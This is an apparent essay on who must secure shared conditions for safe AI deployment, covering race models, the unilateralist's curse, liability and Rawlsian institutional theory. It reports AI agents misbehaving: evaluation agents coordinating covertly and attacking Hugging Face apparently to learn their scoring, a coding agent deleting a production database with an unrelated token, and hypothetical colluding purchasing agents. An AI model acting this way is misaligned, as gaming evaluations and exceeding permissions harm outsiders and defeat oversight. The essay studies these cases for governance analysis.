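# Who must secure the background conditions for safe AI deployment when many actors act independently

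## What are the background conditions of safe AI deployment?

A careful driver gets home safely partly because of what other people have done. Other drivers stop at red lights because the law requires it. A vehicle standard covers the brakes, and a licensing office keeps untrained drivers off the road. If someone causes a crash anyway, compulsory insurance pays for the damage, and investigators work out what went wrong so that engineers can change the next car or junction. No driver can arrange any of this alone, and careful driving gives much less protection without it.

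A safety standard can matter even when it doesn't change the object it covers. In a comment on *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe*, an essay on the Alignment Forum (a website for AI safety research), one reader gives the example of a metal rod for use in a car. The rod is equally strong whether or not a safety standard for such rods exists, but the reader thinks it would be unwise to use it without one.

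The background conditions of safe AI deployment are the shared rules, information, infrastructure and capacities that must be in place for an actor's careful conduct to result in safe deployment. They are separate from each actor's own duties. A developer, the company that trains a model, should test it properly before release. A deployer, the company or public body that puts the model to work, should set sensible limits on what the system may do, and a user should check some of the results. Even if all of them do these things well, a background condition may still be missing.

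The difference matters most for AI agents, systems that use tools to act over many steps, often without a person approving each one. *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* (Hawthorne, 2026) reports that leaders of prominent AI companies have said even the most sophisticated safeguards may not keep agents from taking unauthorised actions that harm third parties. Conduct also becomes part of the background over time. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (Simons, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) points out that customers' habits and their dependence on a product become background conditions for later failures. A company that sells an agent to millions of people therefore changes the circumstances in which everyone else has to be careful.

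### Six conditions

Common minimum safeguards correspond to vehicle standards. New York's RAISE Act, for example, will require AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours from the start of 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Several developers have adopted such measures voluntarily, but they cannot make their competitors do the same. Customers also cannot easily compare what developers promise. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review guided by more than 100 experts, finds that company frameworks differ in the risks they cover and the thresholds they use, and that no standardised external audits exist. Minimum safeguards also go out of date. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) contrasts aircraft software, which stays frozen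 after certification, with AI applications, whose owners may have no control over updates to the underlying model. A safety check may therefore no longer describe the product a few months later.

When companies share knowledge of tests and incidents, they can guard against failures that others have already had. In the summer of 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Matias and Zhang (2026) in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, developers then quickly identified similar incidents at other firms that nobody had discovered or disclosed before. A company sees mostly its own failures, and disclosing them embarrasses it while its competitors get much of the benefit. Public collections of incidents include the AI Incident Database and the AI Incidents Monitor of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation.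 These records lose their value once people stop adding to them or the systems they describe are no longer in use.

Traceability means that an injured party can find out which system acted and on whose behalf. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes one attempt at this, ERC-8004, a proposal from Ethereum blockchain developers that addresses whether an agent is who it claims to be and whether it has behaved well. A firm can name its own agent, but the name is of little use unless someone else checks it. Registers of agents also need updating as agents change owners and models. Developers can also put identifying marks into a model's behaviour or parameters, although making those marks survive later modification remains an open problem, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

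Hardened targets are things an attacker might aim at that have been made harder to attack, such as patched software or DNA suppliers that screen orders for dangerous sequences. According to Idaho National Laboratory, Anthropic has disclosed that its model Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of serious vulnerabilities across every major operating system and browser. Mozilla credited the model with 271 bug fixes in Firefox 150, though the newsletter Resilient Cyber notes that the official security advisory of the same day lists only 41 catalogued vulnerabilities. A careful deployer of AI elsewhere could not have fixed these flaws, and even the software's maker may need outside pressure to improve security. Lawfare recounts how pressure from companies and policymakers led Microsoft to take 8,500 employees off Windows feature work and retrain them in secure design. Screening by one DNA supplier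 also achieves little if customers can order from another that does not screen. Targets stay hardened only if somebody keeps finding new flaws, installing patches and updating the lists of dangerous sequences.

Liability and compensation arrangements determine who pays when care fails, which also affects who takes care. These arrangements were unsettled in late 2026. One of the biggest providers had rewritten its terms to make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes, according to the law firm Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026). Two US senators had announced a bill that would expose both the builders of agents and the businesses running them to civil and criminal liability for hacking. Private contracts cannot fill the gap, because they bind only the parties that sign them, not a stranger whom an agent harms, and the firm that accepted responsibility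 may have no money. Courts, legislators and insurers have to revisit these arrangements as agents take on new tasks, or claims will fall under rules written for products that people operate by hand.

The last condition is the authority and means to halt a dangerous system. A developer that hosts its own model can switch it off, but nobody can recall an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter outside the developer's control. A hosting platform can delete its copy, but others remain. Matias and Zhang cite a June 2026 demonstration by University of Toronto researchers that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. No single machine's owner could stop such a worm. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in a workshop held by NIST, the US standards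 agency, concluded that isolating one host may not be enough when a compromised agent has access to several connected services. Someone must also revoke the agent's credentials, often at several companies, and someone must have the authority to order this. The ability to respond weakens as staff leave and contact lists go out of date, and nobody notices until an emergency unless the parties rehearse.

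### Who the actors are

A single accident can involve several of these parties. Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, describes one at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. In April 2026, a Cursor coding agent running an Anthropic model hit a credential problem, found an access token for the company's cloud provider in an unrelated file, and used the token to delete the storage volume that held the production database. The model developer, the toolmaker, the cloud provider and the deployer each controlled part of what happened.

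| Actor | What it controls | What it cannot settle alone |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Training, tests before release, whether to publish the weights | What others build with the model |
| Cloud providers and hosting platforms | Computing power, accounts, the copies they host | Systems running on other people's machines |
| Deployers | An agent's task, tools and permissions | How the model was trained; what other firms' agents do |
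| Users | Instructions and the checking of results | The design of the product |
| Auditors | Independent examination | Their own access, which someone must grant or order |
| Insurers | Premiums and the terms of cover | Harms for which little data exists |
| Standards bodies | Common technical specifications | Whether anyone complies |
| States | Law, courts and the power to compel | Conduct abroad; knowledge that only companies hold |

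One organisation can occupy several rows. For example, a firm that retrains a downloaded model for its own use is a deployer doing some of a developer's work. But most governance efforts have concentrated on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Simons and colleagues attribute this partly to large training runs needing scarce computing power, which gives governments a convenient place to intervene. Turning a finished model into an agent doesn't require a large training run, so deployers are scattered and receive less attention.

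Actors also differ greatly in what they can manage. Terren (2025), in *Beyond Safe Models*, compares a multinational with in-house lawyers and audit protocols to a small recruitment platform using an off-the-shelf tool, and objects that the EU's AI Act puts both under the same risk classification. The small platform may be just as conscientious, but it depends far more on conditions that others supply.

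### Why a safe model is not enough

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) that, for most questions of misuse, developers cannot build safety into the model. If they could, much of this would be unnecessary. Their main example is phishing. A phishing email might remind somebody of a project deadline and ask them to open a link. Nothing in the text is malicious. The harm lies in the web page behind the link, which is not shown to the model that writes the email. A developer could stop its model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing any emails, including ordinary marketing. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences belong where the attack arrives, in email scanners and lists of blocked addresses.

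Narayanan and Kapoor's claim concerns misuse, and they think it applies less strongly to accidents or bias. They also accept exceptions such as AI-generated child sexual abuse material, which is harmful whatever anyone does with it, so a model should refuse to produce it. Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies that it sometimes makes sense to intervene on the model and sometimes on the system or its setting, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. In practice the two positions are fairly close, since Narayanan and Kapoor do not call work on models useless.

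The spread of agents has changed the argument somewhat. An agent that writes the email, builds the page behind the link and sends the message has much of the context that the model in the 2024 example lacked, so a refusal built into the model could do more good there. Refusals are less dependable in open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can train them out. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) goes further than Narayanan and Kapoor, arguing that safety is a property only of the whole assembly of technology, people and organisations, and that claims about a component without a context of use are "merely technical artifice". The exception for child abuse material suggests that this is too strong. A model's properties affect safety, as a car's brakes do, but they don't fully determine whether its use is safe.

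The same reasoning applies to fairness. In *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence*, Gabriel (2022) argues that the moral properties of algorithms come from the social systems in which people deploy them. The paper builds on John Rawls's idea that justice concerns a society's main institutions.

### A purchasing agent that harms a supplier

Suppose a small furniture maker downloads an open-weight model, trains it further on its purchasing records and uses it as an agent to buy timber at the lowest price it can find. The agent exchanges messages with a rival furniture maker's purchasing agent. The two agents agree to pay no more than a set amount, and a sawmill that sells to both firms loses income without knowing why.

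Everyone in the chain followed their own rules. The developer tested the model for dangerous capabilities before releasing it, and the hosting platform checked it against its terms of service. Both furniture makers set spending limits and read the purchase logs, where they found only low timber prices. The payment company confirmed that every payment was authorised. Competition law may well forbid the agreement, but nobody had applied it by checking what the two agents said to each other about prices.

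The trade publication PYMNTS's *When AI Agents Break the Rules, Who Pays?* (2026) presents an agreement of this kind as a hypothetical, in which the deploying company could face antitrust scrutiny and a separate dispute with its AI supplier over who should have prevented the deal. The law firm Mayer Brown's *The Risks And Disputes That May Arise In Agentic AI* (2026) likewise lists collusion between competitors' agents as a possibility. Experiments have tested a narrower situation. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), one language-model agent negotiated with another over the sale of real consumer products. According to the summary in *When Agents Shop for You* (2026), the agents differed widely in how well they bargained, and some negotiations ended in overspending or unreasonable transactions. The experiment shows that agents can make deals that the people behind them would not have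 wanted. Because each negotiation had only one buyer, it does not show how often rival buyers' agents would combine against a seller.

The sawmill's case shows which conditions are missing. The New York law does not cover a furniture maker with a few million dollars in revenue. Both agents would have passed an identity check, since they were who they claimed to be. To get compensation, the sawmill would first have to learn that an agreement existed, then obtain the messages and find a party that is liable and able to pay. Stopping the two agents would leave every other copy of the model running, and nothing would prevent those copies from making the same bargain elsewhere.

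### Who could supply the conditions

There are five candidates for securing the background conditions. Conscientious individuals might do it together, as engineers, buyers and citizens. Markets might do it, if customers and insurers reward careful firms. Companies might agree on rules together, or states might pass and enforce laws. The fifth candidate is shared technical rules, built into the systems through which agents identify themselves, negotiate and pay. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls for infrastructure of this kind, along with institutions that sanction unacceptable behaviour, but describes the infrastructure for detecting and remedying harm as less mature.

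Four tests apply to each candidate:

- Does it reach those who do not volunteer? The developer of an open-weight model may have signed every pledge on offer, while the person who strips out its safeguards has signed none.
- Does it last under competition? A precaution that costs time or sales is hardest to keep up when a rival drops it.
- Can it detect breaches? In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live US government website in May and August, an episode that Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, recounts. Anthropic reported this itself. An arrangement that relies on such reports will miss the companies that stay silent or never notice.
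- Is it accountable? Whoever can set the terms of access or order a shutdown has power over other people's businesses, and those people need some way to challenge the decision and to remove decision-makers who use the power badly.

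## Does safety follow if each actor takes care?

The sawmill lost income although the developer, the hosting platform and both furniture makers had followed their own rules. Economists and philosophers have modelled several ways this can happen. In some models, firms skip a precaution because it costs them more than it returns. In others, everyone means well but one party misjudges a risk, or a single weak contributor undoes the work of the rest. These distinctions matter because a remedy for one problem may do nothing for another.

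### A safety measure that nobody buys

Suppose five developers would all benefit from a test that finds a dangerous flaw in the software they use to run agents. The test costs 10 to build and is worth 4 to each developer, or 20 in total. A developer that builds it alone has a net loss of 6, while the other four gain 4 each without paying. If each developer considers only its own costs and benefits, nobody builds the test.

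The firms could split the bill, so that each pays 2 and gains 4. But voluntary agreements like this are fragile. Suppose each firm promises to build one such test and share it. If all five keep the promise, each spends 10 and gains 20, for a net gain of 10. A firm that breaks it spends nothing and still gains 16 from the other four tests, which is 6 more than it would have netted by keeping the promise. Each firm does better by breaking the promise whatever the others do, but if they all break it, no tests get built. Economists call this a collective action problem, in which each party does what is best for itself and all end up worse off than if they had coordinated.

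The calculation assumes that a firm cannot stop its rivals from sharing the benefit and that no firm has an unusually large stake. If the test were worth 12 to the biggest developer, that developer would pay for it and the others would use it for free. *A Tale of Two Mechanisms* (2015), a paper on security in connected computer systems, describes a model in which some users can do all the protective work while the rest contribute nothing.

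Some AI safety work fits the example well. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points out that safety research has large upfront costs and that others can use much of what it discovers. But *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) notes that alignment work, which it defines as getting a system to act as its developer intended, also makes the system more useful. A company has good commercial reasons to build a chatbot that follows instructions, but much weaker reasons to pay for measures that protect strangers without improving the product, so those measures are the most likely to be underfunded.

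### Racing to be first

Precautions also take time, which matters when a rival is close. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes how one company may shorten its safety tests to release sooner, and its competitors then do the same. They all end up in roughly the same positions relative to each other as before, but with less testing.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this idea mathematically. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, *c*, between 0 and a maximum, *µ*. It then chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so taking more precautions slows a team down. The winner's project succeeds with probability *s* and ends in disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

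Success is worth 1 to the winner, and disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 the teams don't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The maximum capability *µ* determines how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. When *µ* is high, dropping precautions gives a team only a small advantage.

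If nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own, all the teams choose the same level of safety, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/*µ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *se* to it, so it gains ε*se*/*µ*. But it also faces a higher risk of disaster if it wins, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/*n*. The gain and the loss are equal when *s* = *µ*/(*en*). The risk of disaster is therefore 1 − *µ*/(*en*), or zero if *µ* is at least *en*.

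With *µ* and *e* both equal to 1, the risk is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. An extra competitor makes each team less likely to win, and so less likely to be the one whose carelessness causes the disaster, but the advantage from cutting corners stays the same. If enmity (*e*) falls by half, the risk drops to zero for two teams and to 60% for five.

More surprisingly, the teams are safest when they know least about each other. The figures below come from the paper's formulas, with enmity set to its maximum.

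| What each team knows | 2 teams, *µ* = 1 | 5 teams, *µ* = 1 | 2 teams, *µ* = 3 | 5 teams, *µ* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 40% |
| Only its own | 67% | 83% | 15% | 50% |
| Everybody's | 67% | 83% | 30% | 54% |

When every team's capability is public, the leading team can see how close the runner-up is and takes only as many precautions as its lead allows. The lead tends to be smaller with more teams, so more teams usually mean more danger. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. Then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win in a larger field. At *µ* = 10, the risk falls from 1.3% with two teams to 0.5% with five.

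The result about information concerns who is ahead in the race. It is not a reason to keep quiet about accidents or ways to test for them, which careful firms need to learn about from each other.

Later models give similar results about the number of competitors. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety while trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental work. With more firms, more of the industry's resources go into speed. Above a critical number, the firms keep racing even though they expect achieving AGI to leave them worse off. In an article by the public policy school UChicago Harris (2026), Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so the firm may as well try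 to win.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three companies going from the point where AI automates machine learning engineering to the point where it surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, companies that race get there in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule on how much computing power they put into making AI more capable would lengthen this to 69 months and lower the chance to about 4%. If every company had to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety, five times the usual share in the model, but could still choose its own speed, the chance would fall only to 54%.

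Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then set the strength of competition to make the companies race at the assumed speed, so these figures are not forecasts. The comparison between one company's restraint and a rule for all companies is more useful. If one company slows to the coordinated pace, its rivals slow only part of the way, and the industry gets only part of the safety that a binding rule would bring.

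### One mistake among twenty developers

Separate decisions can go wrong even when nobody is selfish or in a hurry. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers people who can each take an action that affects everyone, and who each want to take it only if it would be good for everyone. They judge independently, and each may be wrong. If the action is harmful, it still goes ahead if just one person mistakenly judges it to be good. The most optimistic judgment therefore decides the outcome, even if the average judgment is accurate.

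One of their examples is the wild rabbit in Australia. Many people could have introduced it, but it took only one. In 1859 a landowner, Thomas Austin, imported a dozen or two, thinking that a few rabbits could do little harm. They multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

Suppose 20 developers each have a dangerous model and must decide whether to publish its weights. Each has a 3% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that all 20 judge correctly is 0.97 to the 20th power, or about 54%, which leaves a 46% chance of at least one dangerous release. If every developer halves its error rate, the chance of a dangerous release is still 26%. If they instead keep the 3% error rate but must all pass a common check that catches nine errors in ten, the chance falls to about 6%.

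The common check does better here partly because of the numbers chosen. The result would be the same if each of the 20 developers became ten times as reliable. But running one good check is probably easier than bringing 20 developers up to that standard, and a compulsory check also covers any developer that would not have improved voluntarily.

The calculation also assumes that the errors are independent, but developers who use similar tests may well miss the same danger. In the extreme case, where all 20 err together, the chance of any dangerous release is only 3%, but all 20 models then go out at once and no developer is left to raise the alarm. The average number of dangerous releases is 0.6 in both cases. Coinciding errors are better if a single release is enough to do all the damage. If the damage grows with each release, independent errors spread it out but don't reduce it on average.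 A common check would also help less than calculated if it relied on the same flawed tests.

A thoughtful developer can correct for the curse by requiring a larger margin of safety when others face the same decision. Bostrom and colleagues calculate the best margin for an example in which estimates of an action's value have a typical error of 1. Two people should each act only if they estimate the value at more than 0.54, and with four people the threshold rises to 1. But the correction works only if the developers know roughly how many others are deciding and all of them apply it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) observes that even people trying to act responsibly will probably disagree about what is safe.

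One objection is that society has benefited a good deal from people who acted alone. If Daniel Ellsberg had deferred to colleagues with the same security clearance, he would presumably not have leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going. Bostrom and colleagues take this objection seriously but suggest that people may remember such mavericks' successes better than their failures. The objection seems weakest for decisions like publishing a model's weights, because a developer can still publish after waiting but can't undo a release.

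### Which contributor matters most

How much damage a careless firm can do depends on how everyone's efforts combine. The economist Jack Hirshleifer set out the main possibilities in *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983). On a low-lying island where each resident maintains one stretch of the sea wall, everyone's protection from flooding depends on the lowest stretch. When several anti-missile batteries fire at one incoming missile, only the best shot matters. In other cases, such as cutting air pollution, everyone's efforts add up.

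Suppose four firms each put 9 units of effort into safety and a fifth puts in 2. If one of the four adds another unit, total effort rises from 38 to 39 and the highest effort from 9 to 10, but the lowest stays at 2. Only the fifth firm can improve protection that depends on the weakest contributor.

The six background conditions combine in different ways, and most of them have parts that behave differently.

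| Condition | How contributions combine |
|---|---|
| Common minimum safeguards | Weakest, where an attacker can pick the least protected model; sum, for accidents that affect each firm's own customers |
| Shared knowledge of tests and incidents | Sum, for incident reports; best, for a new test that anyone can copy |
| Traceability | Weakest, if an agent can register wherever the checks are loosest |
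| Hardened targets | Best, for finding a flaw and writing the patch; sum, for installing it; weakest, for DNA screening |
| Liability and compensation | Sum, where each insured firm covers its own victims; weakest, where firms can move to the laxest jurisdiction |
| Authority and means to halt a system | Best, for a model on one company's servers; weakest, once copies are in many hands |

If a good depends on the single best effort, one willing supplier can provide it. For example, one company or foundation could pay for a new test and publish it. Voluntary effort helps least with goods that depend on the weakest contributor, because the firms that volunteer are usually the ones already doing well. Someone has to be able to help the weakest firm or compel it to improve.

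### The dangerous valley

A partial safety improvement can leave society worse off, a problem Guest and colleagues call the dangerous valley. A developer will not release a system that is likely to ruin the company. If engineers make the system somewhat safer, releasing it may become worth the risk for the company but not for society, because other people would bear most of the damage from a disaster. Release is good for both only when the system is much safer.

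Suppose that releasing a system would earn its developer 100, and that a disaster would cost the developer 200, which is everything the company is worth. The developer gains on average if the chance of disaster is below 50%. Society as a whole would gain 300 from the release but lose 10,000 in a disaster, so it benefits only if the chance is below 3%. If engineers reduce the risk from 60% to 20%, the developer will release a system it would otherwise have held back, and society will face an expected loss of 2,000 in return for a gain of 300.

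The engineers did nothing wrong, and Guest and colleagues still consider alignment work extremely valuable. But its benefit depends on either getting all the way across the valley or letting someone who counts outsiders' losses decide on release. For example, they suggest that a regulator could block releases that carry more risk than society will accept. Their argument assumes that the developer knows how risky the system is. An overconfident developer might release it even earlier, and Guest and colleagues warn that partial progress on safety can cause overconfidence.

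### Testing the models against events

There is little direct evidence that people developing AI behave as the race models predict. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an online game in which 338 participants played in pairs, each as a company developing a technology. Each round, a player chose either safe development, which moved the company one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved it one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The player who was ahead at the end won a prize, but each unsafe choice raised the winner's risk of losing everything, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

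The researchers had predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, but they found no significant difference. Players' general attitudes to risk did not predict their choices either. In further analysis, the researchers found that players were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so, and that those who were behind took more risks than those who were ahead.

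This is what one would expect in a race, but it is not strong evidence. The researchers had not planned these analyses in advance, and they caution against reading the results as cause and effect. Every player had a rival, so the experiment cannot show whether people would have been more careful without one. The players also bore the risk themselves, whereas the main worry about AI is harm to others. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) extends the game to more than two companies, but its players are language models, so its results are little evidence of how managers would behave.

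The gap between open-weight and closed models matters for the unilateralist's curse and for protection that depends on the weakest contributor. In late September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, with a score of 58. Xiaomi claimed the highest score among open-weight models, 46.3 for its MiMo-V2.6-Pro. The gap was still clear, and the companies that controlled the most capable systems could still restrict or withdraw them.

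The gap offers only limited protection. It measures general ability, and a model may be dangerous well before it leads an index. The Toronto researchers' adaptive computer worm, for instance, ran on publicly available models. New abilities have also spread quickly. AI Safety Fundamentals, a training programme, reports that researchers at Huawei released a model of comparable size about a year after OpenAI announced GPT-3, and that about six developers had done so roughly six months later. Once a model's weights are public, its safeguards can be removed with a few hundred dollars and ordinary computers, according to 2023 research cited by Guest and colleagues. Precautions by the leading developers can therefore delay a danger without preventing it.

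Openness could also slow the race. In Gan's model, if all companies immediately published their discoveries about capabilities, none could get ahead, and they would slow down to the coordinated pace. Gan adds that real companies publish late and keep some research private. Even if every company published immediately, this would give more people access to the discoveries, which could increase the number able to make a dangerous mistake.

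The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is a clear case of harm to an outsider. It happened during a cybersecurity evaluation that OpenAI had designed, with safeguards OpenAI had chosen. OpenAI's technical report traces the break-in to the company's own agents, which were taking part in the evaluation. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated independently and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to find out how the evaluation scored them.

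The attack took place from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not conclude that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July. However careful Hugging Face was with its own systems, it could not have supervised OpenAI's test, and it had no quick way to learn whose agents had attacked it.

The incident supports the point about externalities, costs that fall on people other than the decision-makers. It is weaker evidence for the race models, since a company with no competitors could also run a test that gets out of control. It also casts some doubt on the assumption that errors are independent. Matias and Zhang reported that developers soon found similar incidents at other firms, so several companies had apparently made related mistakes around the same time.

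### When separate care is enough

Many AI failures are small and easy to fix. If a furniture maker's agent orders the wrong timber, the company sends it back, pays for the transport and lowers the agent's spending limit. The company bears most of the cost, so it has good reason to avoid repeating the mistake. Bostrom and colleagues also accept that the unilateralist's curse is milder when people can undo an action, although undoing it takes effort and the action may cause some damage before anyone notices. Competition does not always reduce safety, either. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that liability, coordination and the commercial benefits of reliable systems can all change the outcome.

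Parties who deal with each other repeatedly can also enforce a promise themselves. Suppose the five developers share new tests every year and will all stop for good if one fails to deliver. A firm that keeps its promise gains 10 a year, while a firm that breaks it gains 16 once and nothing afterwards. Keeping the promise is worthwhile if the firms see at least a 37.5% chance each year that the arrangement will continue to the next. If the others take an extra year to notice a breach, the chance must be at least 61%. Cooperation is therefore easier when there are few firms and each can see what the others are doing.

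Scientists have managed something similar with a risky technology. Bostrom and colleagues recount that in mid-1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. The pause held until a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, where participants broadly agreed on guidelines for continuing. But it lasted less than a year, so it provides little evidence on whether such restraint could last as long as AI development may require.

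In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two AI companies that care only about profit would slow down without government intervention. In their model, each company can speed up or pause at any time. The safety threshold, which is the level of capability that safety research and institutions can handle, rises at a steady rate. If the leading company passes this threshold, a disaster may permanently end both companies' profits.

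When the risk is low, the companies race. When it is high, racing is no longer stable, and they can limit their speed to the pace of safety progress because each has too much to lose. At intermediate risk, either outcome is possible. Restraint is more likely when safety progresses faster and when companies are more patient. So a rival does not by itself make a race inevitable, contrary to what people in the industry sometimes claim.

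Restraint becomes harder if companies can hide what they have built, because a company that advances in secret can build a larger lead before its rival responds. When companies can respond to each other over time, openness about capabilities helps each check that the other is still showing restraint. Armstrong and colleagues found that information makes a race more dangerous, but the teams in their model choose once and cannot react to each other.

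Even successful cooperation between companies may leave everyone else exposed to disaster. Suppose profits grow by 20% a year if both companies race and by 10% if both keep pace with safety. In the simplest version of Fudenberg and Koh's model, where the risk is constant once the companies pass the threshold, two evenly matched companies prefer the slower pace only if racing carries at least about a 10% risk of disaster each year. At 5%, they would both rather race. The calculation includes the profits they would lose in a disaster, but not anyone else's losses.

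## Does the duty fall on institutions or on everyone?

Companies that restrain each other to protect their profits may still leave outsiders in danger, so somebody has to take the outsiders' losses into account. This duty may fall on institutions such as legislatures, courts and regulators, in which case firms and individuals do enough if they follow the rules. Or everyone may have to care about the overall result. Philosophers have debated this question for half a century, but mostly about income and opportunity rather than safety.

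### How fair deals can undo fairness

In *The Basic Structure as Subject* (1978), the American philosopher John Rawls made the best-known case that the duty falls on institutions. The basic structure is his term for a society's main institutions, such as the constitution, property law, the economy and the family, and how they fit together.

Rawls argues that a fair distribution of possessions can become unfair over time even if nobody steals, cheats or breaks a contract. He is rejecting an attractive idea associated with John Locke, that honest dealing from a fair starting point keeps things fair. Rawls thinks a fair agreement also requires suitable background conditions, so that neither party is too desperate to refuse and neither has bought influence over the legislature. Honest dealing can gradually erode these conditions.

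A simple game (not Rawls's own) shows how. Suppose 100,000 people start with $100 each, and in every round each person's coin toss raises or lowers their money by 20%. After 50 rounds the average is still about $100, but the person in the middle has only about $36, and the richest tenth hold more than half of the money. This happens even though every toss is fair and nobody cheats. In a real society, the winners could also buy better schooling for their children and more political influence, which would make the next round less fair.

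People cannot prevent this by being careful, because each of them sees only a few transactions, while the result depends on millions of others and on a good deal of luck. A legislature could not solve the problem by giving everyone stricter rules for their own deals, either. A rule such as "do not sell your house if the sale will contribute to excessive inequality in 30 years" would require information that no seller has. Rawls argues that rules for individuals have to be simple enough to follow and should not force people to bargain with crowds of distant strangers.

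So institutions have to keep making the corrections. Rawls has in mind inheritance laws, taxes and public education. Suppose that after each round of the game, everyone pays a tenth of their money into a pool and takes out an equal share. Even a person who lost all 50 tosses would then have about $36, as much as the middle person has without the pool. Rawls later compared such rules to the draft in professional basketball, which lets the weakest teams choose new players first. The draft keeps the teams evenly matched from year to year, so each team can concentrate on winning.

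Philosophers call this a division of moral labour. Institutions look after overall outcomes, and individuals and firms pursue their own aims within the rules. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls (1921—2002)* describes fairness, on this view, as a background matter for constitutional and legal provisions, which leaves people free to live as they see fit. The idea is appealing for AI because a small furniture maker, for example, cannot investigate every agent that its own agent might meet. On Rawls's view, nobody should expect it to, provided that someone else has that job.

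### What the rules leave open

In *Where the Action Is* (1997), the philosopher G. A. Cohen objects that a society can have excellent laws and still be unjust because of what people choose to do within them.

Cohen mainly criticizes Rawls's difference principle, which allows some people to have more than others only if this benefits the worst off. Suppose a surgeon would be content to earn $150,000 a year but refuses to work for less than $300,000. The inequality seems justified if paying the higher salary is the only way to keep a hospital open for poor patients, but it is necessary only because the surgeon insists on it.

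Better rules would not easily solve this. The government cannot tell which surgeons are bluffing. A high tax on all of them would drive away the ones who meant it, and an order to keep working would take away their free choice of occupation, which Rawls wants to protect. Cohen concludes that a just society also needs an ethos, meaning shared norms that guide the choices the law leaves open. A surgeon who shared the ethos would accept the lower salary voluntarily.

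AI safety has a similar problem. A law can require a developer to test a model for dangerous abilities, but it is much harder to write one that makes testers look thoroughly when they would rather not find anything that delays the release.

Defenders of Rawls might say that the basic structure includes customs as well as laws. Cohen thinks Rawls has a problem either way. If the basic structure consists of laws alone, Rawls has no good reason to leave out customs that affect people just as deeply, such as the expectation that a wife with a full-time job will also do most of the housework. If it includes customs, it can no longer be separated from people's choices, because a custom exists only as long as people keep following it.

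Andrew Williams replied in *Incentives, Inequality, and Publicity* (1998) that principles of justice must be public, so that people can check whether others are complying. Anyone can look up a tax rate, but it is hard to find out whether a surgeon wants $300,000 out of greed or because of some burden that would justify it. Cohen disagreed, pointing out that people in wartime Britain expected each other to do their bit, although nobody could say exactly how much that was.

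Cohen seems right that a vague demand can still be a demand. But Williams's point matters more for safety than for salaries. The sawmill in the earlier example cannot tell how conscientious the furniture makers' staff are, and an ethos that outsiders cannot check gives them little assurance. An ethos is more useful inside an organisation, where colleagues can see who takes the tests seriously.

### One set of principles or two

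Liam Murphy goes further than Cohen. In *Institutions and the Demands of Justice* (1998), he argues that the same basic principles apply to institutions and to people. If it matters that the poor should be better off, it matters to a finance minister and a private citizen alike. Institutions are only a means to that goal, though if they are much better at achieving it, people should usually leave the work to them.

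The disagreement matters in practice when institutions are missing or bad. Rawls gives individuals a natural duty to support just institutions and to help create them where they don't exist. Murphy asks why people should care about creating these institutions but not as directly about the purpose they serve.

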